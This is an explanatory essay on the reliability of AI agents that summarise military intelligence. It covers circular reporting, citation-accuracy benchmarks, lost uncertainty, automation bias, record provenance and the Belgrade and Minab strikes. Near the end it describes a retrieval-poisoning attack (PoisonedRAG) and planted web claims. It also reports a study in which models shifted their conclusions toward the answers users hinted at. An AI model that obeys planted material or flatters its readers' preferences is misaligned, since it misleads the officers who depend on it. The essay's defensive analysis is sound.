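Suppose the officer traces the quarry entry to its source, an American report of an interview with a lorry driver who delivered fuel to the site. The agent has also found a report from an allied intelligence service that puts the battery at the quarry, but that service spoke to the same driver. The second report therefore isn't independent confirmation, although it looks like it because the two reports come from different countries and differ in date and wording.

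Counting copies of one report as separate sources inflates the officer's confidence. Suppose that, before reading anything, the officer sees a 50 per cent chance that the battery is at the quarry, and that the driver is three times as likely to report it there if it is there as if it is not. Each independent report of this quality multiplies the odds by three, so after *n* reports the odds are 3ⁿ to 1. One report gives 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. Counting the allied report as a second source raises this to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, and counting a third copy raises it to 96 per cent. In Directive 203's terms, the judgement goes from "likely" to "very likely" to "almost certain" without any new evidence.

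A program can prevent this by counting origins instead of documents. It starts from the sentence and follows every arrow back to items with no earlier source in the record. Here both paths lead back to the driver, so the program reports two documents and one origin.

The method works only if the record goes back to the original source. If the allied service describes the driver only as "a reliable source", the allied path ends there and the program counts him as two origins. Curveball's case had a similar gap, because a foreign service stood between him and the Americans. A program should label such an origin as unknown and not treat it as independent. Even separate origins may not be independent, since two drivers may have heard the same rumour or the enemy may have deceived both. The count is therefore an upper limit on the number of independent sources.

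Agents add a new way for reports to circulate. If yesterday's summary goes into the archive, today's agent may retrieve it as evidence for the quarry, and tomorrow's agent may find two summaries that agree. To stop this, software should never count a machine-written summary as an origin.

Staff can also follow the arrows forward. If the driver turns out to have lied, a program could list every report that used the account and warn their readers. In 2002 such a list could have shown analysts that they were still relying on an informant whom the DIA had already declared a fabricator.

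### Citing a source without exposing it

An enemy who obtained a complete graph could trace a published judgement back to the driver. ODNI therefore requires the sourcing in a report to fit the report's own classification. Analysts may leave out details, such as a secret title, if an authorised reader can still find the document. Some documents have identifiers that are unclassified and releasable, and these can stay in a less secret copy when the rest of the endnote is removed. In a report with a tear-line, the endnotes go above the line so that someone who receives only the lower part cannot see them. The agency removes all sourcing from a public release.

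ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) calls for tear-line versions at the lowest classification that still protects the sources, and applies the sourcing rules to all analytic products. Agencies cannot always fully satisfy both demands. Source descriptors ease the conflict because readers usually need to know how far to trust an informant, not who the informant is. "A person with direct access to the site, whose reliability is not yet established" would be enough for most readers of the quarry report. "A driver who delivered fuel to the quarry last week" is more informative, but if only three drivers made deliveries, it narrows the enemy's suspects to those three.

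Agents should not write these descriptions themselves, because it is safer for the program to copy the originator's wording unchanged. Directive 206 requires the description of an intelligence source to come from the source document, and an analyst who changes it substantially must say so and explain why. An agent that paraphrases could turn "indirect access" into "access", or combine harmless details from two reports into a description that fits one person. The program can also add a fact from the graph that exposes very little, such as "both reports rest on the same person".

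For the allied battalion's version, the agent must reassess the probability without the signals report. If it kept a "very likely" that depended on the intercept, an allied officer might notice that one image from yesterday cannot support so much confidence, and guess that the Americans had another source. A weaker judgement still gives the helicopter crews a reason to avoid the orchard.

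## How often do machine summaries and citations get it wrong?

An officer who can open every source behind a summary still has to decide how many to check, which depends on how often agents make mistakes. Error rates vary widely in public tests. In 2026 the best of three open-source research agents cited sources that fully supported about two-thirds of its statements, while some agents that summarised one document at a time made very few mistakes. These figures come mainly from web research, medicine and news, because intelligence agencies have published hardly any of their own.

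### Two ways to score citations

Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement beside them. An invented summary of the air-defence battery shows the difference:

| Statement | Citation | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Three launchers stood in an orchard beside the crossing yesterday afternoon. | Imagery report | Yes |
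| The battery's radar transmitted at 04:10 today. | Signals report | Yes |
| A photograph posted last night shows a launcher on a road. | Social-media post | Yes |
| The battery remains at the quarry. | Database entry | Only partly, because the entry is nine days old |
| The crossing can carry heavy vehicles. | None | No source to check |

Three of the five statements have full support, so recall is 60 per cent. Three of the four citations support their statement, so precision is 75 per cent. The uncited statement lowers recall but does not affect precision, so an agent can improve its precision by citing less.

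Researchers also differ on whether a citation counts if it supports only part of a statement. The scoring rules in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) accept a citation as relevant if it supports some of the statement's key points. Under these rules, the database entry would pass and precision would rise to 100 per cent, but the dangerous sentence would still be in the summary. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a common test of research agents, pairs each statement with the web page it cites, calculates the share of supported pairs in each task, and averages those shares across tasks. Its "citation accuracy" is therefore a form of precision and ignores claims without a citation.

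Neither score measures truth, since the source itself may be wrong or out of date.

### Research agents on the open web

The civilian systems most similar to an intelligence agent are "deep research" systems, which search the web over many steps and write a long report with citations. In early tests on DeepResearch Bench, their citation accuracy ranged from 78 per cent for OpenAI's system to 94 per cent for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). *ReportBench* (2025) found that 79 per cent of cited statements in OpenAI's reports matched their source, compared with 73 per cent in reports from Google's Gemini.

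Recall is lower. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured it at 58.7, 28.5 and 7.1 per cent for three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks. On a larger set of 50 tasks, the best of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, reached 64.5 per cent recall and 87.6 per cent precision. The weakest system ran entirely on a small model and often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Its reports still scored about as well for general quality as the second system's, so a polished report is not evidence that its citations are sound.

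Hirsch and colleagues also traced where the errors began. In these systems, one agent summarises search results, another writes notes from the summaries, and a coordinating agent assembles the report. Summaries of a single document contained mistakes in 0.9 per cent of sampled sentences in one system and 14.9 per cent in the system with the small model. In AI-Q, notes that combined several documents had mistakes in 70.8 per cent of sampled sentences, perhaps partly because a weaker model wrote them. Yet the coordinating agent introduced 85 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. Of all the errors in those reports, about 31 per cent were unsupported claims and the rest were citation faults.

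When the researchers gave the coordinating agent original extracts instead of another agent's notes, recall rose by about five points and precision reached 94 per cent. An instruction not to use uncited information raised recall by the same amount. The first result suggests letting the agent write the battery summary directly from the four items. The exact percentages are uncertain because a language model did the marking, and it agreed with human markers on 76 per cent of a 50-sentence sample.

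Scores fall further in specialised subjects. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real papers in three models' answers to unsolved biomedical questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37 per cent of cases and partly supported it in 47 per cent. In the other 16 per cent it was the wrong paper, although that share was 11 per cent when a different model acted as judge.

Models can still make claims their sources don't fully support when they are required to quote them. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotations, which fully supported between 34 and 79 per cent of the claims, depending on the model. Quotations that gave no support were rare. When support was incomplete, the claim usually went somewhat further than the quotation, as "remains at the quarry" does.

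Newer systems still overstate their sources. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (November 2026) gave six systems papers and tested whether they could tell which research questions were still open. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a supplied paper came close to the question. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of those 26 and 3 of the 12 correct ones.

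Recall figures for the strongest commercial products are hard to find. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares nine systems, including ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6, but it verifies only claims that could affect how a report is judged and does not score that verification separately.

### Summaries of analysis and news

*GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to intelligence work by testing six open-weight models on 250 questions about 415 public reports, on subjects such as armed conflict, sanctions and cyber threats. A plain keyword search found the right report for about 97 per cent of the questions in the wider benchmark. To test reading alone, the researchers gave each model the correct passages. The best model still gave flawed answers to 28 per cent of factual questions, 38 per cent of comparisons, 47 per cent of questions that needed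 an inference and 70 per cent of questions about risk.

These rates include minor flaws, and about 9 per cent of the answers contained unsupported facts. The figure for risk is also uncertain, because risk questions make up 4 per cent of the benchmark and the sample probably held only about 11 of them. The best model, Llama 3.3, dates from 2024, and current models should do better. But the pattern could plausibly hold for newer models too, because a question about what a report implies leaves more room for invention than one about what it states.

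News provides the largest test. In February 2025 the BBC published results for four chatbots that had answered 100 questions using its articles. It found significant problems in 51 per cent of the answers and altered or invented quotations in 13 per cent, according to Mondo's *AI nas uči pogrešno?*. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then repeated the exercise with 22 organisations in 18 countries and 14 languages, as EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes. Journalists marked more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time* gives the main results:

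- 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem.
- 31 per cent had serious problems with sourcing.
- 20 per cent had major problems with accuracy.

Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing (beSpacific, *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*). *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish research organisation presented a replication with similar results in January 2026. A second international round seems not to have taken place, since *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) still cited the October 2025 figures in July.

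These rates probably overstate the risk for an AI agent in military intelligence. Public chatbots choose sources from the whole web, while an agent on a military network can search a collection that staff have already logged and graded. The chatbots in the study are also more than a year old.

### When sources conflict

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports a test by German researchers on an actual intelligence task. The researchers gave soldiers 50 news articles for a task about the 2017 sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. About a third of the articles were unrelated to the attack. Western governments blamed the Syrian air force, while Syria, Russia and Iran maintained that a bomb had hit an insurgent gas store. Fourteen soldiers had an AI tool that searched, summarised and highlighted names, and 15 had only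 keyword search. Both groups had 30 minutes. The researchers compared their answers with those of seven experienced analysts, who took almost four hours on average.

The soldiers with AI scored higher overall, and their probability estimates were closer to the experts'. Their advantage was clearest on questions with a short factual answer, such as the number of injured. There was no significant difference on questions that required weighing longer and less clear arguments. The AI search also got both trick questions wrong. When asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed, it gave an answer even though the correct one was "none". An agent may also give an unsupported answer when an officer asks where the battery is and none of the items can establish its location. The experiment was small and used an older tool, so it is better evidence of a difference between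 factual and ambiguous questions than of any particular error rate.

Agents may also favour the answer the reader seems to want. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen (2026) had fourteen models analyse invented data on hospital mergers with a known correct conclusion. Hints about the desired result shifted the models' conclusions, and the models that did best under neutral wording were often the easiest to sway. A commander who asks for evidence that the battery has left the quarry could therefore get a more confident report than one who asks where it is. Staff could test for this by asking the question both ways and comparing the answers.

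None of these experiments planted false reports to test whether an agent would detect them, so there is little evidence of how an agent would have handled Curveball. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) sets a standard for verified intelligence: traceable claims, well-calibrated confidence, visible disagreement between sources and review by an analyst. None of the papers it covers shows a language-model system fully meeting that standard.

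### How "probably" disappears

A summary can mislead by dropping a word of doubt, even if it keeps every fact. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested this on 1,200 medical documents with phrases such as "possible pneumonia". Three small or mid-sized models wrote summaries for other clinicians. They kept the original degree of certainty for only 43 to 46 per cent of the findings they mentioned and turned roughly 40 per cent into definite statements. They rarely added doubt. Explicitly instructing the models to preserve uncertainty raised the success rate to between 56 and 63 per cent.

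Some of the apparent failures may be faults in the benchmark, since human reviewers found that only 82 per cent of its labels were correct. But the errors overwhelmingly made claims sound more certain. One of the models identified the degree of certainty 78 per cent of the time when Du and colleagues asked it directly, so the main difficulty is carrying the wording over. *The summary that ate the caveat*, an online article, describes a 2025 study in *Royal Society Open Science* which found that AI summaries of scientific papers were about five times as likely as experts' summaries to omit the limits on a finding.

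The probability words that a model chooses are unreliable too. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), "almost certain" from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, corresponded to an average probability of 68 per cent on one set of science questions. American analysts may use the phrase only for probabilities of at least 95 per cent. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models reported an average confidence of 94 per cent regardless of how good their explanations were.

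Intelligence services have an advantage over hospitals here, because their analysts must choose from a short list of defined terms, such as "likely". A program can find each term in a source, check that the summary keeps it and stop the report if it is missing. Looser wording, such as "from somewhere near the crossing", would be harder to check.

### Small errors in a long report

Even a low error rate per statement can make an error likely in a long report. If each statement is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, a report of *n* statements contains no errors with probability *pⁿ*. If *p* is 0.97, a report of 40 statements has about a 30 per cent chance (0.97⁴⁰) of containing no errors.

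| Chance that each statement is right | Report of 10 statements has no error | Report of 40 statements has no error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 1.5% |
| 97% | 74% | 30% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

Shorter reports are less likely to contain an error because they have fewer statements. For 95 per cent of a brigade's 40-statement reports to be free of error, its agent can get no more than about one statement in 800 wrong.

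In practice errors are correlated, because several statements often depend on the same record or the same misreading. Suppose the 40 statements fall into four groups of ten, and each group depends on one record that is right with probability 0.97. The average number of errors stays at 1.2 per report, but 89 per cent of reports now contain none and the rest contain at least ten. These errors are harder to catch, because ten sentences that agree appear to confirm one another.

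Automatic checking also helps less when the checker's errors correlate with the writing model's. Suppose a second program catches 21 of every 26 wrong statements, the rate at which the systems in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* caught their own. If its misses are independent of the writing model's errors, the share of flawless 40-statement reports rises from 30 to about 79 per cent. If it tends to accept those errors, the gain could be close to zero. Using another company's model as the checker may help less than buyers expect. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), different models favoured the same citations, whereas eight human experts showed no such shared preference.

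The same systems also raised false alarms, rejecting a quarter of the correct claims. At that rate, a checker would flag about ten correct statements in the 40-statement report for every wrong one, and a busy officer would soon learn to ignore it. These rates come from only 38 claims, but checkers were also unreliable in a larger test. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models on a deliberately difficult set of citations. The best scored 0.75 at judging whether a source supports a claim, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The differences between the models were too small to be statistically reliable, so an agency gains little by paying for the most expensive one.

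### Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Most plans for AI agents in intelligence work rely on a person to read the result. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, can lead that person to accept wrong output or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested the first kind by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, about half of it wrong, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the right answer was visible, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Among only the trials where the AI's advice was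 wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

One of the three, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that training against automation bias could be effective. The study's results are consistent with that view but cannot prove it, because the cadets differed from the public in more than their training, and the public took the test three years earlier.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of trials, about as often as the public. This figure may exaggerate their distrust. The study counted a rejection whenever a participant did not switch answers, and its total of 516 trials is about the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, which suggests that it included cadets whose first answer was already right.

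Reviewing a summary is probably harder than the cadets' task. An officer usually reads the agent's version first and must open a source to see the evidence, whereas the cadets had the evidence in front of them and committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. An agent that is right 97 per cent of the time also gives its reviewer little reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

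Their experiment could not test the second kind of failure, which matters more for summaries. If the agent leaves out the imagery report, the officer sees no wrong sentence to reject. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. The article argues this point but provides no measurements for summaries.

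Reviewers may also misjudge the source itself. In an experiment, 32 intelligence analysts could tell real images from AI-generated ones 72 per cent of the time, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*. Half an hour of training added nine percentage points, largely because the analysts mistook fewer real images for fakes. An officer who opens the social-media photograph of the launcher could still be wrong about whether it is genuine.

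A headquarters could test its reviewers with little effort by planting errors, including omissions, in some practice summaries and counting how many the reviewers find. That count would be better evidence of how well they check summaries than a log showing that somebody clicked "approve".

### Must language models fail on complex tasks?

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that beyond a certain complexity, language models can neither carry out a task nor verify that someone else has done it correctly. On this view, no amount of engineering will make agents dependable. Vishal Sikka works at the AI company Vianai.

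The argument is that a model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token, or fragment of text, that it produces. The amount depends on the size of the model and the length of the text before it. If a problem needs more arithmetic than that, the model cannot have worked out the answer and can only produce something that looks like one. For example, a reconnaissance drone can visit 20 sites in about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, and a model that immediately names the shortest route has not compared them.

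This limit applies to a model that replies immediately, but it applies differently to an agent. A model that reasons at length performs a new round of arithmetic for every token, and it can write down intermediate results and use them later. Its limit depends on how much text it may produce and how many mistakes it makes. Tools make a bigger difference, because an agent can write a short program for the drone's route that uses a standard method, needs roughly 400 million steps and finishes within seconds on an ordinary computer. The model still has to write the program correctly, but the computer performs the steps. Some problems are too large for any computer to solve exactly, and a human staff could not solve them exactly either.

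An earlier proof, *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), reached a similar conclusion by a different method. It states that it does not cover errors on problems within a model's capabilities. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), a reply, accepts the theorem but disputes its practical importance.

Neither theorem explains most of the errors in the tests of summaries, because keeping the word "possible" or noticing that a database entry is nine days old takes very little computation.

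## How can an agent tell which record is authoritative?

An agent needs to know more than the date on a database entry to decide whether to rely on it. The decision depends on four properties, which people often conflate under words such as "trusted" or "verified". A record is genuine if it comes from the person or organisation named as its source. It is unaltered if nobody has changed it since. It is authoritative if an organisation has designated it as the one to use for that fact. It is still true if it matches the world today.

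A record can have some of these properties without the others. The entry that places the air-defence battery at the quarry may be genuine, unaltered and authoritative but wrong, because the battery left last week. The social-media photograph is not authoritative, and nobody knows who took it, but it may correctly show where a launcher was.

| Property | What can establish it | The quarry entry |
|---|---|---|
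| Genuine | A digital signature and a certificate | Passes if the database office signed it |
| Unaltered | A hash covered by the signature | Passes if the hash still matches |
| Authoritative | A decision by the organisation | Passes if the headquarters has chosen this database for enemy positions |
| Still true | A fresh observation | Doubtful, because yesterday's imagery shows launchers elsewhere |

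Cryptography can establish that a record is genuine and unaltered, but no calculation on a file can show that a launcher is still at the recorded location. Cryptography can also protect a list of authoritative records from forgery, but people have to draw up the list.

### How a signature ties a record to its owner

Suppose the office that runs the database wants readers to be able to check that an entry really comes from it. This takes three steps:

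1. The office's software computes a hash, a short string calculated from the whole entry. SHA-256, a widely used method, always produces 256 bits. Changing "12 kilometres" to "13 kilometres" gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second entry with the same one.
2. The software signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the office holds. Anyone can have the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one.
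3. A certificate authority, an organisation that the network's administrators trust, confirms who holds the key. It then issues a certificate, a signed statement that links the public key to the office's name until a set date.

The office signs an entry by computing *s* = Sign(private key, *H*(entry)), where *H* is the hash function. The program that fetches the entry for the agent computes Verify(public key, *H*(entry), *s*), which returns yes or no. The program also checks that a trusted authority issued the public key's certificate and has not revoked it. If the result is yes and the certificate is valid, someone with the office's private key signed exactly this text.

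A hash without a signature gives little protection, because an intruder who changes the entry can replace the hash too. A signature without a certificate shows only that someone signed the entry with a particular key, not whose key it is. Even all three together fail if a thief copies the private key, and they cannot detect wrong coordinates typed by an authorised clerk.

An intruder could also give the agent last week's position for the battery, because the office's signature on the old entry still passes the check after the office publishes a new one. To prevent this, the office can sign a frequently updated list of current versions.

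The ordinary software around the language model, rather than the model itself, should make these checks and withhold any entry that fails. Anybody can type "signature verified" into a document, and the model might mistake those words for the result of a real check.

### Labels and photographs

NATO applies the same technique to its handling labels, the machine-readable markings that state an item's classification and who may receive it. The standard STANAG 4774 sets a common format for the label, with fields for the security policy, the classification and categories such as releasability. A second standard, STANAG 4778, specifies how to bind a label or other metadata to the content. The label can be stored inside the file, in a wrapper that also holds the file, or in a separate file that points to the content.

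In the stronger form of binding, software signs the label together with a hash of the content. If someone moved the "releasable to allies" label from the imagery report to the signals report, the hash would not match and a gateway could refuse to send the report. Without a signature, anyone who can edit the file can swap the label. An owner could bind the date of an observation in the same way, so that copying an old sighting into a new file would not make it look recent.

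Content Credentials serve a similar purpose for photographs and video, using an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media organisations. A camera that supports the standard stores details such as the device and the time, adds a hash of the image and signs the result. An editing program can add a signed record of its changes and link it to the earlier record, which creates a small provenance record.

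If the photograph of the launcher had carried credentials, they might have shown when it was taken. Their absence means little, because many cameras do not create them and many websites strip them out. Even valid credentials would not prove that the launcher was real, because a camera can sign a picture of an inflatable decoy.

### Who designates the record?

Organisations have to designate an authoritative source for each kind of fact. A headquarters might use one database for enemy positions and another for sites it must not strike, each with a different owner. It also has to decide which copies to treat as authoritative, because staff export data into spreadsheets and slides that soon become outdated.

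ODNI's *Intelligence Community Data Management* (Directive 504) provides part of what American intelligence agencies need to identify authoritative records. Each agency must appoint a chief data officer and name people accountable for managing its data from collection to disposal. It must also describe its data in a shared catalogue and write a plan for managing them, normally before collection and otherwise within 30 days. An agent could use the catalogue to find out who is responsible for the quarry entry.

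The directive has no explicit rule for choosing an authoritative source when two databases in the catalogue conflict. It also requires agencies to apply common tags to older electronic data only "to the extent practicable", although an agent most needs to know a record's age and owner when the record is old. Agencies may list some especially sensitive data in a separate inventory, so even a search of the whole catalogue may miss the best record.

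The US Army set up a Data Operation Center in early 2026 to support its divisions. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration* reports that the Army's chief data officer, David Markowitz, said the Center makes authoritative data readily available to units building applications. This should save each unit from hunting for its own copy. But Colonel Richard Becker of the Army's intelligence command said at the same event that the department lacked "a good grasp" of where its data were, and an organisation cannot choose between two records of a site if it does not know that it has both.

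### ContextNest: approved versions only

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a document store that the software company PromptOwl develops for agents. The store determines which documents an agent may use, and an ordinary search engine can then look for relevant passages in them.

An author submits each new version of a document as a draft. A reviewer responsible for that document, folder or topic has to approve the draft before an agent can read it, and reviewers cannot approve their own work. Each approval creates a checkpoint, a numbered snapshot that lists the current version of every document. When an agent opens a document, the software logs the version and the checkpoint, so an investigator can reconstruct what the agent read months later. By default, the software approves new documents automatically, so the approval rule applies only if an organisation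 turns it on.

ContextNest links the versions of a document with hashes. For version *n*, the link is

*cₙ* = *H*(*cₙ₋₁*, hash of the content, version number, editor, time).

Changing an old version, or the name of its editor, breaks its link and every later one. But the formula for the links uses no secret key, so an intruder who controlled the whole store could recompute every later link and checkpoint. To detect this, an agency would need to sign the latest checkpoint or keep a copy of it where the intruder could not reach it.

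Sulpovar and colleagues tested ContextNest on 30 questions where outdated versions of documents could mislead the search. Answers based on ContextNest passed 97 per cent of the time, compared with 90 to 93 per cent for keyword search, and the model read about a third as much text. The gain in accuracy amounts to only one or two answers, so the reduction in text is the firmer result.

Another test repeated 50 queries on an artificial collection of 1,060 documents. ContextNest and keyword search returned the same documents every time. A search engine that compares meanings gave varying results for 80 per cent of the queries. On average, its result sets had 61 per cent of their combined documents in common. An investigator who reran such a search might therefore not find what the agent had found, which is a good reason to log the documents themselves.

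ContextNest's design guarantees six properties, including a known author, a known version and a record of use. It does not guarantee that the information is true, and Sulpovar and colleagues state that it offers no protection against a reviewer who approves false information. It could even make the summary about the battery worse. If a reviewer had approved the quarry entry but had not yet approved yesterday's imagery report, the agent would see only the quarry entry.

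### Belgrade, 1999: every database had the old address

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring about 20 people. The CIA had proposed the target because it believed the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency, which was actually a few hundred metres away.

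George Tenet, then the CIA's director, explained the error to the House intelligence committee in July 1999. An officer had the procurement agency's street address but not its exact position, so the officer estimated it from the numbering on parallel streets. That method can help a soldier navigate but is too imprecise for aiming a bomb. Nothing in the satellite images identified the building as an embassy.

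Staff should have caught the mistake when they checked for sites that aircraft must avoid, but the intelligence and military databases still listed the embassy at the address it had left in 1996. Another review compared the target's coordinates with data from the same original work, so it could not reveal the error. One intelligence officer doubted the location and telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead. China rejected the American explanation.

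Signatures would not have helped, because nobody had forged or altered the databases. An agent that searched them for embassies near the target would have found none and could have reported that the site was clear. It should instead report that the databases list no embassy there and say when somebody last checked that part of the city. The date matters because a missing entry is evidence of a clear site only if someone would have recorded any embassy there by now.

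### Minab, 2026: old data, and a disputed role for AI

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reports 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

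The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Its officials had planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In testimony to Congress in May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, linked the impact to a US attack. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to attribute the strike to the United States. Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously to news organisations.

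These accounts agree that outdated data contributed. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a March New York Times report of a preliminary finding that Central Command officers had derived the coordinates from old DIA data. Two sources told Reuters the same month that staff appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence (The Straits Times, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*). Walls separated the school from the base by about 2017, and satellite images from 2018 show painted walls and a football pitch.

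The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the most detailed account, drawing on officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the authoritative record still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff reviewed the building several times but no one updated the entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input, and the Pentagon is years late in replacing it.

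CNN reported in July that the military's software had warned that some target records needed checking. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that senior commanders set these alerts aside. Two sources told CNN that the commanders did so for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets, according to the version of the story on KEYT's site. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed sites, such as the school, until last.

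AI's role is less certain. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited former military officials and others who blamed the people who build target lists. The officials who later spoke to the Los Angeles Times also criticized how staff used AI, saying that some personnel at Central Command had relied too much on Palantir's Maven system and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent data. Maven had also cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

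These accounts are compatible if staff expected a warning about the school itself, since the existing alerts flagged only the age of records. The evidence suggests that people failed to maintain and check the data, and that reliance on AI and a tight schedule made this failure worse. It does not show that AI mistook the school for a base, because the site was already classified as a military facility when it entered Maven. None of these accounts attributes the error to an agent built on a language model.

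The site also went without a review by Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm, which the Pentagon had cut from ten people to one. The officials said such reviews had been routine in recent years, though not mandatory. It is uncertain whether a review would have identified the school.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the newspaper that these functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but an outsider cannot judge them without knowing how many errors they miss. The functions would also need access to the system that holds the analyst's note.

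### Planted and synthetic material

Adversaries can also plant false records where an agent will find them. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, intelligence consultant Krohley (2025) warns that AI agents can run thousands of fake accounts and produce false news reports, videos and satellite images. Krohley proposes using other agents to detect such material and sending more people to report what they see on the ground. The article contains no measurements, but researchers have tested parts of the threat.

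*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues), a paper presented at a security conference in 2025, examined attacks on document collections that a language model searches. For each targeted question, the researchers added five false texts to a collection of millions. One part of each text resembled the question, so that the search engine would return it, and the rest supported a false answer. The models gave that answer about 90 per cent of the time. The result shows that a few false documents can be enough to mislead a model, but it does not predict the success rate against a current agent, because the attackers had to know roughly what the user would ask and the models are now old.

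Studies disagree about how often chatbots repeat false claims planted on the open web. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, in about a third of their answers. An August 2025 study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found such claims in only 5 per cent of answers. Its explanation was that chatbots draw on these sites mainly when reliable sources have published little on a subject. This is often the case with military questions. Few people write about a particular river crossing, so a handful of planted posts could make up most of what an agent finds.

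The 2026 test of ContextNest suggests restricting the agent to approved documents as one defence. An intelligence service cannot do this with all open-source material, because much of its value lies in being new and coming from strangers. The service can keep such material in a separate collection and have the agent treat it as a lead until another source confirms it. A signature added when the material arrives would prove only that nobody had changed it since. A planted document may also contain instructions for the agent, but a false claim alone is enough to corrupt a summary.

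Open-source systems are also exposed to intruders because they need a connection to the internet. In November 2026 the press reported a breach of an unclassified system that the CIA and ODNI use to analyse public material. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (Volz, Pager and Barnes) reports that the intrusion exposed some unclassified information, but that it was unclear exactly what. People familiar with the case said that classified material was safe. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media* reports that information from other agencies, possibly including the NGA, may also have been exposed. CNN reported early signs that the intrusion originated in China, but no official finding has identified the attacker.

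None of these reports mentions altered data, so the breach is not a known case of poisoning, but it could help someone who wanted to plant material. A security adviser quoted by IBTimes UK said that access to analysts' searches could reveal American priorities and blind spots. The attack in *PoisonedRAG* requires the questions that analysts are likely to ask, and those searches would supply them. Officials have not disclosed whether the intruder saw any searches.

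### Rules for expired and conflicting records

Every record should have an expiry time that depends on how quickly the fact changes. Suppose a battery moves at random times, on average once every three days. The chance that it is still in place after *t* days is e^(−*t*/3), or about 5 per cent after nine days. If a headquarters wants at least an 80 per cent chance that a recorded position is current, the entry must expire after about 16 hours.

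Buildings change much more slowly, but a long target list can still contain many errors. If 1 per cent of sites change their use each year, a ten-year-old entry still has about a 90 per cent chance of being right, but a list of 1,000 such entries would contain about 95 errors. Updating mobile sites first was therefore reasonable, but the fixed sites still needed checking before a strike. An entry's age should be measured from when someone last observed the fact, not from when an analyst saved the entry.
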